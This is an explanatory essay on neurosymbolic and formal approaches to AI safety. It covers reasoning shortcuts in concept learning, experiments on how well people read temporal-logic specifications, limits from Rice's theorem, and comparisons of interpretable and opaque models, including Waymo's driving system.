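A camera produces millions of numbers, and nobody can write down by hand which of them mean that a pedestrian is in the road. In a *neurosymbolic system*, a neural network usually turns the image into symbols, and fixed logical rules then determine a decision from those symbols. Labeling every symbol in every image is expensive, so developers often train the network only on the final decisions and hope that the rules will force it to learn the intended symbols.

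Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, studied how this can fail. They use the term *reasoning shortcut* for a network that fits the training decisions as well as possible with symbols that don't mean what they should. Suppose there are two symbols, A and B, and the correct decision is "yes" when exactly one of them is true. A network that inverts both symbols makes no errors:

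| True A, B | Correct decision | Network's A, B | System's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | no | false, false | no |
| true, false | yes | false, true | yes |
| false, true | yes | true, false | yes |
| false, false | no | true, true | no |

More data can't help, because the table already covers every case. To count the shortcuts, let g be the true values of the symbols, α(g) the values the network outputs, and β the rule that turns symbols into decisions. The network fits the data perfectly if

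β(α(g)) = β(g), for every g in the training data.

Each of the four rows has two outputs that give the correct decision, so 2⁴ = 16 mappings fit, and 15 of them are shortcuts. As in Putnam's argument, the shortcuts make all the sentences true with the wrong references. Here, though, a person can look at the pictures and see that A is wrong.

Marconato and colleagues ran a similar test with three symbols, where the decision depended on whether the number of true symbols was odd. They trained three neurosymbolic methods on every possible combination of true and false symbols until each method had produced 30 nearly perfect networks. All 90 had learned shortcuts.

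They also trained networks to add two handwritten digits, using only the sums as labels. If the training data contained just 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network could read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4, and still get both sums right. In the experiment, the networks saw 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and count both missed and false identifications against the network:

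| Method | Score on sums | Score on digits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |

Networks trained with the Semantic Loss got almost every sum right while misidentifying almost every digit. A developer who checked only the sums would have concluded that the networks could identify the digits.

The problem is less extreme but still serious in real driving scenes. The system had to choose among four actions, such as stopping or turning left, using 21 symbols for things like obstacles and a clear road. DeepProbLog, which guarantees that its decisions obey the rules, scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on symbols.

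*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains why it matters what the symbols refer to, even when the decisions are right. Suppose the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and the network outputs *red light* for both. The car stops correctly for a pedestrian, but gives a red light as its reason. If an engineer then reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when a pedestrian is in the road. Formal verification doesn't catch the mistake if it uses the network's own symbol for pedestrians. A program could prove that the car always stops when *pedestrian* is true, even if the symbol stays false in front of real pedestrians.

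They acknowledge that nobody knows how common shortcuts are in deployed systems, because the evidence comes mostly from benchmarks. Shortcuts also do no harm if people only need the system to make accurate decisions that obey the rules in the conditions it was trained for. But the case for formal languages depends on using the symbols for explanation, correction and proof, and shortcuts undermine all three.

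### Remedies and their price

Shortcuts arise when the rules treat different symbols, or different values of a symbol, alike. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) calls these similarities symmetries and shows how to search for them before training. Deciding whether a set of rules allows any shortcuts is coNP-complete and finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so no known method for either problem is fast in every case. Ruling out simple swaps doesn't always prevent shortcuts, because longer rotations may remain, such as one that turns 1 into 2, 2 into 3 and 3 into 1.

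One repair is to make each symbol depend only on its own part of the input. When Marconato and colleagues did this, the shortcuts disappeared from the experiment with three symbols. If the same small network reads each part, for example, it has to invert all three symbols or none, and inverting all three gives the wrong decision. But the restriction doesn't help with "exactly one of A and B", where inverting both gives the right decision. The networks that misread the digits already had this restriction.

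Another repair is to train the network on several tasks that use the same symbols. Networks trained to predict both the sum and the product of two digits scored between 98.3 and 99.8 on the digits, compared with zero for the sum alone. The second task helps because the sum s and product p together determine which digits are in the pair: they are the solutions of x² − sx + p = 0. Few real applications have a second task that identifies the symbols this well.

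Developers can also pay people to label some of the symbols. In the driving experiment, this raised the score on symbols from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered the score on actions from 71.4 to 68.2. With the even and odd digits, labeling some of the symbols left DeepProbLog's digit score at 0.1, but adding a penalty that encouraged networks to use all ten digits equally often raised it to 88.0. The labels and penalty together gave 98.6 for Logic Tensor Networks but only 41.5 for the Semantic Loss, so a remedy that works for one method may fail for another.

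Recent work tries to use fewer labels. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labeled example of each concept to choose among the interpretations that the final decisions allow. In the example with A and B, if the network reads each symbol separately and treats similar images alike, one labeled picture of A prevents it from inverting A, and the rule then prevents it from inverting B. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) instead matches each network output to exactly one basic statement in the logic, and reports significantly fewer shortcuts on variants of the handwritten digit tasks. It also describes a second way to satisfy rules without learning anything, in which a network obeys "if burglary then alarm" by never reporting a burglary.

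*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) adds a mild preference for combinations of concepts that fit a formal description of how the concepts relate. This can break a tie between confused concepts only if the description treats them differently.

Other methods leave the ambiguity in the symbols unresolved but make it visible. Many neurosymbolic systems give each symbol its own probability and treat the symbols as independent. Suppose the decision is "yes" when exactly one of A and B is true, and the network has no evidence about which one it is. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, all four combinations get 0.25, and the correct decision gets only 0.5. Training therefore pushes the network to give one combination a probability near 1, even if it is the wrong one. A method called BEARS trains several networks that fit the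 decisions but differ in their symbols, and combines their answers. A 2025 method uses a diffusion model, which can represent that A and B are never both true here. Both methods can give A a probability near 0.5 while giving the correct decision a probability near 1.

According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, remedies can greatly reduce or even remove shortcuts, but no known effective remedy avoids substantial labeling costs. Tests on handwritten digits provide little evidence of how well a single labeled example would work for a concept as varied as "pedestrian".

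### What an auditor can infer from a name

A symbol's name is evidence of what the person who chose it had in mind. How the symbol gets its value determines whether the name is also evidence of what the symbol responds to. If a calibrated thermometer sets the value, an auditor can trust the name about as much as the label on a gauge, but if a network learned the symbol from final decisions alone, she can infer almost nothing from the name, even when all the decisions are correct. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) likewise says that formal guarantees cover what the user wanted only if the computations respect the symbols' intended meanings.

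The auditor can do better by testing the symbols themselves. From the rules, she can tell which symbols a conclusion depends on and which ones the network could confuse without changing a decision. For the car, she would choose pictures of pedestrians at green lights, because these separate the two symbols that the rule treats alike. If the network classifies all 300 randomly chosen pictures of this kind correctly, she can be 95% confident that its error rate on such pictures is below 1%. The result doesn't cover snow or fancy dress if the pictures include neither. But she has tested one symbol instead of the whole system's behavior, and the result applies to every rule that uses the symbol under the same conditions.

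## Can people understand a large formal system?

An auditor who has tested every symbol in a knowledge base still has to work out what the rules do together. In a 2013 survey for MIRI, Muehlhauser wrote that a logical system with 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he wasn't sure this would hold for 100,000 of each. He also raised questions about the labels "logic-based" and "Bayesian", since people can use either approach to express a probabilistic model of the world, and about inspection tools.

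Suppose the auditor spends ten seconds on each rule. She can read 200 rules in about half an hour and 100,000 in seven working weeks. But any two rules might interact, and n rules form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If she also spends ten seconds on each pair, the 19,900 pairs among 200 rules would take her 55 hours. The 5 billion or so pairs among 100,000 rules would take nearly 1,600 years without a break.

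### Understanding the parts without following the whole

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three meanings of "transparent". *Simulatability* means that a person can work through the model's whole computation in a reasonable time. *Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own. *Algorithmic transparency* is about the learning algorithm. For example, mathematicians can prove that training a linear model always leads to the same solution.

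A large knowledge base can be decomposable without being simulatable. Suppose a robot in a care home has 100,000 rules, including these two:

- If a patient has a fever, open her window.
- If a ground-floor window is open at night, lock the door of that room.

The first rule provides fresh air, and the second keeps burglars out of the rest of the building. Each rule is easy to understand on its own, but together they lock a sick patient in her room. Nobody can work through 100,000 rules in their head to see what the robot will do on a given night, so the auditor may miss this problem unless she happens to think about both rules at once.

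Lipton points out that a large model may need only a short computation for each decision. A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on each path can have 2²⁰, or about a million, endings. A patient can follow her own path in a minute, but an auditor would have to check about a million paths to find out whether any of them ends badly. Lipton concludes that rule systems, decision trees and linear models are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a large one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still restricts the depth of its decision trees so that people can follow them.

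Even decomposability can be misleading. In Lipton's example, a linear model may associate vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes variables for old age or a weak immune system. Readers therefore can't interpret the weight on vaccination without knowing what else is in the model. As for Muehlhauser's second question, the label predicts little unless we also know the model's size and how much its parts depend on each other.

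### Checking a robot's rules

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. In STL, G[0,30] means "at every step from 0 to 30" and F[0,30] means "at some step from 0 to 30". Suppose a robot wins a game if it reaches a flag within 30 steps and never comes within one space of an opponent. Let d be its distance from the nearest opponent, and consider the specification

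G[0,20](d > 1) ∧ F[0,30](at the flag).

This allows the robot to run into an opponent at step 25 on its way to the flag, even though it looks like a description of winning.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people notice such gaps. They showed specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid to 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person judged 30 cases, deciding whether the rules guaranteed a win, allowed a loss or were impossible to obey. They got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool guaranteed a win, so someone who always gave that answer could expect to score 50%.

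Participants were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This bias is dangerous in an auditor, who must find the plans that fail. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

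The notation doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The specifications were also short, with 17 to 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News that they were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system."

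Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to help people by having them draw examples before answering. They recruited 55 people and simplified the question to whether a specification guaranteed a win. Two of the three groups had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the rules before answering "yes", or one losing path that obeyed them before answering "no". For one of these groups, a program checked that the paths obeyed the rules. Accuracy averaged 65%, where guessing would give 50%, and didn't differ significantly between the three groups, although the two that drew paths took about twice as long.

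In the group without the program, a third of the paths people drew broke the rules. When a specification allowed a loss, people who correctly said so were less likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the specification than people who wrongly approved it. Some of the correct answers therefore seem to have come from misreading the rules. People who read the rules well enough to draw three valid winning paths could still miss the losing one.

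Both experiments used an artificial game, and most of the participants were new to the task. Siu and colleagues don't claim that the figures apply to real robots, and suggest that auditors or lawyers, who are trained to look for ways around rules, might do better. Neither experiment asked anyone to predict a robot's behavior from the weights of a neural network, which would surely have been harder. The results are evidence against assuming that people can check a formal specification by reading it. Much of the field has assumed this. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed that temporal logic is interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

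### Misreading a single formula

Working out everything that a specification allows is harder than understanding what it means. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could understand specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), a simpler relative of STL. They became interested in this after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL to an audience of researchers, and apparently nobody else in the room noticed.

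Students on a logic course mistranslated 23% of short LTL formulas into English in one year and 24% in the next. Researchers who had used LTL before mistranslated 15%. Both groups did worse when translating English into LTL, with the students getting 47% wrong in both years and the researchers 28%.

The most common mistake in writing was to leave out "always". One of McIlraith's examples of an instruction for a household robot is not to vacuum while someone is sleeping. In LTL this is

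always (sleeping → not vacuuming).

Without "always", the formula applies only to the first moment, and the robot may vacuum beside a sleeping person from the second moment on.

Another common mistake concerned "until". In LTL, "the door is locked until the nurse arrives" entails that the nurse will arrive. In ordinary English it doesn't, and about half of the first group of students and nine of the eleven in the second missed this when reading similar formulas. Although LTL's semantics is exact, a designer who takes "until" in its everyday sense can still enter such a sentence into a knowledge base as a fact, and the system can then infer that the nurse will arrive.

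### Seeing inside a simple model

Understanding a model might also help people notice its errors while they use it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that added up contributions from either two or eight features, such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some people saw how much each feature contributed, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same predictions for almost all the apartments.

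People who saw the inside of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people who were shown the eight-feature model as a black box, although most would have been more accurate if they had.

The most surprising result involved a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see this figure corrected the price less than people who couldn't, and the same happened in a second experiment with lower prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from noticing that the apartment was unusual. In the last experiment, they told some participants which apartments were unusual, and the difference essentially disappeared among those participants.

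The two experiments bear on Muehlhauser's question about inspection tools. His example was an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, partly because of an unclear display. In the robot experiment, translating formulas into English or trees made no significant difference, while in the apartment experiment a note about an unusual case did. The tasks were too different for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that a good tool has to direct people's attention to the right case, and more readable notation may not be enough.

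Newer studies of specifications often don't measure understanding. For *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students gave machine-written specifications of computer programs ratings that didn't differ significantly from those for the reference specifications. High ratings are weak evidence of understanding, given how confident Siu's experts were when they were wrong. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students completed 85.7% of their tasks with the help of an AI tool, but they were writing specifications, not judging them. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a plan for a more direct test, in which people will answer questions about the same property written in two formal languages. One specification will contain a deliberately wrong clause, to catch readers who answer from memory.

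### Exact meanings and unpredictable programs

For some questions about program behavior, no general method exists, however good the reader or the tool. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Suppose somebody claims to have a checker that can tell whether any given program will ever unlock a door. Take a program P that has no access to the door, and write a new program Q with two instructions:

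1. Run P.
2. Unlock the door.

Q unlocks the door exactly when P stops. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible. The same argument works for other properties, such as ever sending an email or exceeding a dose.

Exact semantics therefore doesn't guarantee predictability. The theorem applies to programs in a universal probabilistic language because such a language can express any computation. It doesn't apply to a single pass through a neural network, which always ends after a fixed number of steps, but it does apply to networks that run in a loop with unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so every question about them is decidable in principle, but one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, too many to check one by one.

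However, Rice's theorem doesn't prevent designers from proving things about a particular program, especially if they write it with the proof in mind. They can also choose a less expressive language. McIlraith points out that formal languages correspond to machines of different power, from finite-state machines up to Turing machines, which can carry out any computation. If a robot's situation consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, it has only 1,048,576 possible states. A computer can explore all of them and determine whether the robot could ever break an LTL rule.

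This reply is convincing for a controller that fills baths or locks doors. It is less convincing for a general-purpose AI, because of Doyle and Patil's objection that restricted languages leave out too much. For example, an open-universe model with no limit on the number of aircraft can't be represented as a finite-state machine.

### Asking a machine to read the rules

People don't have to read 5 billion pairs of rules if a program can search for the rules' consequences. The care-home auditor can ask for a situation in which the rules require the robot to lock in a patient who has a fever. If the rules are propositional, the program can find one, such as when the patient is on the ground floor at night. The auditor then has to judge one case instead of 100,000 rules. After she changes a rule, she can search again, and if no such situations remain, the program can prove it.

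Muehlhauser thought large Bayesian networks might have an advantage here, because we can ask one "what it believes about X" but can't necessarily do the same with a logical system. In first-order logic, the search for an answer may never end. In a decidable language, it always ends and shows whether X follows, its negation follows, or neither does. A Bayesian network instead gives a probability for X, although computing it may take impossibly long. So whether people can query a large system depends more on the restrictions its designers accepted than on whether it uses logic or probability.

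A correct answer may still be impossible to understand. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle a problem about dividing whole numbers into two groups. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, which is too long for anyone to read, though a program can check it.

The auditor also has to think to ask about locked doors. Hurley and colleagues suggest that machines could show people edge cases automatically. STL can measure how close a robot comes to breaking a rule. For the rule that d must stay above 1, the score is the smallest value of d − 1 along the path, so a robot that comes no closer than 1.2 meters scores 0.2. A program could look for the paths with the lowest positive scores and show them to the auditor. But the score only measures how close a path comes to breaking the rule as written. If the rule covers only the first 20 steps, a collision at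 step 25 doesn't affect the score.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) starts from the person's judgments instead of a finished formula. The user accepts or rejects examples of behavior, and the program eliminates every formula that disagrees with an answer. She might accept a run in which a robot picks up a package and then delivers it, but reject one in which it does both at once. If each answer eliminated half of the remaining formulas, 20 answers would be enough to choose among a million. This method avoids the mistakes people make when they write LTL, but it can't find the right formula if that formula isn't among the candidates.

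Formal queries can also help people investigate neural networks, because a network's behavior can be recorded. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents a tool that lets laypeople use queries based on temporal logic to ask about a trained agent's behavior. *SPECOLA* (2026) describes similar checks on recorded runs of robots, and notes that somebody first has to connect the symbols in each rule to the state of the simulator. Such checks cover only the recorded runs, while a query to a knowledge base can cover every situation that the knowledge base's language can describe.

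Researchers often study what a network represents by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the network's activations. For example, to learn whether a care robot's network represents that a patient is asleep, they could collect recordings of sleeping and waking patients, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe is right 95% of the time, the activations contain information about sleep, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, the researchers have to change the activations and see whether the robot acts differently. Anthropic's researchers did a similar test when they replaced "spider" with "ant". If the probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that the probe can't detect.

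With a knowledge base, the auditor can check whether *asleep* follows from what the robot has stored and, if so, which sentences it follows from. She needs no training examples, and if the language is decidable, she can always find out when it doesn't follow. But she can ask only about things the language has symbols for. If the designers never included a symbol for pain, no query will reveal what the robot has recorded about it, whereas a network may have learned to represent pain even though nobody intended it to.

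## What does the formal approach cost in capability?

Many researchers concluded long ago that designers give up capability to gain understanding. In his survey for MIRI, Muehlhauser quotes Nusser, who wrote in 2009 that rule systems, decision trees and linear models are easy to interpret but usually predict less well than neural networks. Muehlhauser also describes a graph on which Schultz and Cronin placed several methods by transparency and by robustness, meaning usefulness across many problems. The most robust methods tended to be the least transparent.

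Whether a formal system has to be less capable depends on the task, and on whether people write its knowledge or a program learns it.

### Why hand-written knowledge fell behind

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built expert systems by interviewing specialists, turning the answers into rules, watching the rules fail, and interviewing the specialists again. They called this slow process the *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck*. Cyc's team, for example, added fewer than 100 assertions per person per working day.

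Programs can copy some knowledge, such as a singer's date of birth, from existing records, which avoids the bottleneck of writing it by hand. Russell mentions Google's Knowledge Graph, which in 2020 held 500 billion facts about 5 billion things and directly answered more than a third of all searches. Writing those facts by hand at Cyc's pace would have taken about 20 million person-years. Copying works less well for common sense, because few records state, for example, that a person carrying a ladder can't easily turn around in a corridor.

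Hand-written rules also fail in cases their writers never considered. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, programmers of early self-driving cars decided what to record about each object, such as a vehicle's type, speed and whether its turn signal was on. Such a record leaves out the angle of a pedestrian's head, which may show whether she has seen the car. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the self-driving company Waymo, told Understanding AI that driving has "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer." Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a similar reason for scrapping his company's hand-built modules. They were easier to debug, but "codifying human values was really difficult".

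Perception was harder still. Turning a camera by a fraction of a degree changes almost every pixel value, even though the scene is the same. Sutton recalls in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that vision researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges or simple shapes such as cylinders. Modern networks have little built in beyond the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the image, and they perform much better.

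### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, found the same pattern in chess, Go and speech recognition. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their systems, which helped at first. Then progress leveled off, and a rival method that could use far more computation overtook theirs. Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation, which makes little difference during a typical research project but an enormous one soon afterwards.

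As a hypothetical example, suppose a chess program full of expert advice starts 200 rating points ahead of one that only searches. Each doubling of computation adds 50 points to the searching program and nothing to the other, and computers double in speed every two years. The searching program would catch up in eight years.

The example assumes that the expert program gains nothing from faster computers. Sutton admits that a program could use both knowledge and computation. He thinks they compete in practice, because researchers have limited time and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

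His cases are stronger evidence against hand-written advice than against formal languages. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched through positions using the exact rules of the game, which are a formal world model. In speech recognition, methods based on hidden Markov models were the first to outperform those built on hand-coded knowledge of words and vocal tracts. A hidden Markov model is a kind of Bayesian network, and these methods took its probabilities from data. Deep learning overtook them only decades later.

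Russell also expects AI systems to learn most of their knowledge, but in separate parts that people can state and check. Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and would build in only the methods for discovering those contents. If he is right, a formal version of what a capable system knows would be too long for people to read, whether people or a machine wrote it.

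Some sceptics conclude that logic-based systems, which fell behind in the 1990s, would not work even with decades more effort. This is reasonable for hand-written general knowledge, because Cyc has already had decades of work. The conclusion is less secure for formal knowledge that programs learn, because researchers have spent far less money and computation on that.

If the same sceptics also believe that neural networks are too unpredictable to be safe, they can recommend only a halt. One reply is that if the weaker technology is much safer, people could agree to use it anyway. Muehlhauser likewise thought designers of safety-critical systems should put reliability above capability. But the larger the gap in capability, the more a company or country would gain by breaking such an agreement.

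### Tables whose columns have meanings

Cynthia Rudin disputes that interpretability always reduces capability. She argued in her 2019 article that interpretable models often perform as well as opaque ones on tables in which each column has a plain meaning, such as a person's age or number of prior offences.

The main contenders are *additive models*, which compute a score of the form

score = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

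Here b is a constant and each xᵢ is the value in one column. A person can plot each function fᵢ as a curve, for example to see how the risk of a disease rises with age. The last term adds functions of selected pairs of columns. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns all these functions from data, using small decision trees.

*BAM* (Koike, 2026) compares EBM with a neural network and with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The table gives results for the better of these two opaque models, and also for Koike's bivariate additive model (BAM), which is simpler than EBM. The first three datasets use the typical size of the error, so lower is better. The others use the AUC, which is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better.

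| Data | EBM with pairs | Better opaque model | BAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices (error) | 0.462 | 0.469 | 0.589 |
| Bicycle rentals (error) | 49.4 | 40.6 | 66.0 |
| Wine ratings (error) | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.721 |
| Titanic survival (AUC) | 0.865 | 0.852 | 0.869 |
| Income (AUC) | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.912 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.824 |

EBM was level or slightly ahead on four of the six datasets, but its error on bicycle rentals was 22% higher. Columns interact strongly in that dataset. For example, 8 a.m. may be busy on a working day and quiet on a Sunday, so a model can't just add separate contributions from the hour and the day. Without functions of pairs of columns, EBM's error doubled to 99.8. XGBoost can also combine three or more columns, which EBM can't. Koike didn't tune the models, so tuning might change their ranking.

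Koike doubts that EBM is as readable as people assume, because its curves are often too jagged to compare with what experts know. BAM uses only 15 smooth hills and valleys, each over at most two columns. A version with three of them gave one Titanic passenger the score

−0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 ≈ −1.92,

which converts to a 13% chance of survival. Nearly all of it comes from the −2.012 for the passenger's age and class, and historians can check whether that makes sense. This extra simplicity cost little on the three yes-or-no questions, but it raised the error by 27% for house prices and 34% for bicycles compared with EBM.

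Larger comparisons give Rudin's claim less support. Opaque networks trained on huge numbers of other tables now lead TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, according to a ranking of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). When *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, EBM had an Elo rating of 1,292 after tuning, compared with 1,532 for LightGBM, a relative of XGBoost, and 1,569 for the best neural network. The 277-point gap between EBM and that network means that the network should win about 83% of their comparisons.

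Elo ratings count wins and ignore margins, so a model that always loses narrowly can have a low rating. Koike's figures suggest that many of EBM's losses are small. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a similar, earlier finding by Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites a newer comparison, by Kruschel and colleagues, as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between interpretability and performance. Its own tests on 216 datasets can't show whether the trade-off exists, because they compared interpretable models only with each other.

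These studies measure how much capability models lose by being readable, not by having defined meanings. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that boosted trees work much like ordinary decision trees. Every question in an XGBoost model, such as whether a patient is over 60, has a definite meaning, although there are too many questions for anyone to follow. So on tabular data, a system with exact semantics can come close to the best neural networks.

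Rudin's claim doesn't extend to images or language. The 5,000th pixel may show a coat in one photograph and the sky in the next, so no curve for that pixel would mean anything. Erickson and colleagues left out datasets that come from images because it is unclear whether methods for tables are a reasonable choice there. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, an additive model for text would have 1.25 billion possible word pairs, and still couldn't handle "I wouldn't say that nobody enjoyed it", whose meaning depends on several words and their order. Open-ended tasks, such as writing a program or planning a trip, have no fixed list of answers to score.

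### Russell's forecast, four years on

In 2022 Russell thought it likely that within a decade AI would move back from end-to-end deep learning toward modular systems with defined meanings, built on logic and probability. He acknowledged that many researchers disagreed. He also considered it "overly optimistic" to suggest that general-purpose AI needed only more data or computing power.

The decade has more than five years left, but the leading systems have mostly moved the other way. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best AI score was about 5% in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected version. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without training, the best AI score was 0.5% in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC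 Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that in September Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context.

The same kind of network increasingly uses formal languages as tools. It can write and run code, or write a proof that another program checks. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Russell's forecast has partly come true, because the exact meaning of the proofs lets people trust results that they couldn't trust from the network alone, but the model's own knowledge is still in its weights.

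Russell gave Waymo's self-driving car as an example of the approach he expected to return, but its current design mixes learned parts with explicit representations. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large learned parts. The first combines data from cameras, lidar and radar. The second, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are physically clear. The third predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path. These parts exchange learned vectors, and engineers can train the whole system end to end. The system also produces explicit representations of objects and road features, which help a separate layer check the planned path.

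Waymo has since put even more emphasis on learning. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) recommends replacing many specialized modules with a few large models, so that the system learns what is relevant from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors". The paper still rejects a single black box. The checking layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, but it uses AI itself, so it falls short of the formal verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues want. Waymo also supplies some knowledge directly by giving its cars detailed maps.

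The separate parts make testing easier. Engineers who know which objects are in a scene can check whether the first part found them all. Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single network is an easy way to start but "wildly inadequate" for safe driving at scale.

*ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, with 82% to 92% fewer crashes than average human drivers, depending on the type of crash. These are the company's own figures. Russell had suggested that deep learning's weaknesses might help cause self-driving cars to fail, which hasn't happened to Waymo. Its car is now better evidence for the weak form of the proposal, which puts explicit checks around a learned system, than for a general return to formal knowledge.

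### More than one trade-off

Schultz and Cronin's graph has a single axis for what a method can do. Accuracy, data, computation, correction and breadth need separate axes, because formal systems do well on some and badly on others. The comparisons on tables show that the loss of accuracy can be close to zero.

Explicit knowledge often reduces the *data* a system needs, but networks can now get the same benefit. Before it is given any real data, TabAbax trains on tables that a program generates. The program draws a random graph without loops, much like a Bayesian network, gives each variable a random function of its causes, and generates rows. The network learns to fill in a hidden column from a few labeled examples. It can then do the same for a real table in one pass, without further training. Cheng and colleagues found that improving the program raised the network's Elo rating on numerical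 predictions by 228 points. Russell was right that prior knowledge matters, but here people state that knowledge in a program, and an opaque network does the inference.

Formal systems can need the least *computation* or the most. To score a patient, an EBM with 20 columns and 20 pairs of columns looks up 40 numbers and adds them, while a large language model needs billions of multiplications for each word. But exact inference in a probabilistic program may be too slow to use. Large networks can be too slow as well, and Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them because the originals are too large to run in a car. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports an "interpretability tax", meaning that methods that deliberately look for short models take significantly longer to train.

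Readable models are easier to correct. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described an additive model that had learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. In the records, asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often, because hospitals gave them intensive care at once. A doctor who used the model to choose which patients to send home would have endangered those with asthma. The researchers could see the term for asthma and remove it. Such a correction can make a model less accurate on the old records, where the pattern was real, and the repair would then appear as a loss in a comparison of accuracy on those records.

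The biggest loss in capability is breadth. In 2026 no formal system without a large learned component competes with frontier networks at general tasks, such as answering questions on any subject, writing software to order or working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. NET-VISA detects earthquakes and explosions better than the older system it was compared with, but can do nothing else. If the strong form of the proposal were built today, it couldn't do most of what people now use AI for. The weak form keeps the network's breadth, but loses some capability whenever the checker blocks a good action because it can't confirm that the action is safe.

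## Can learned systems write the formal knowledge for us?

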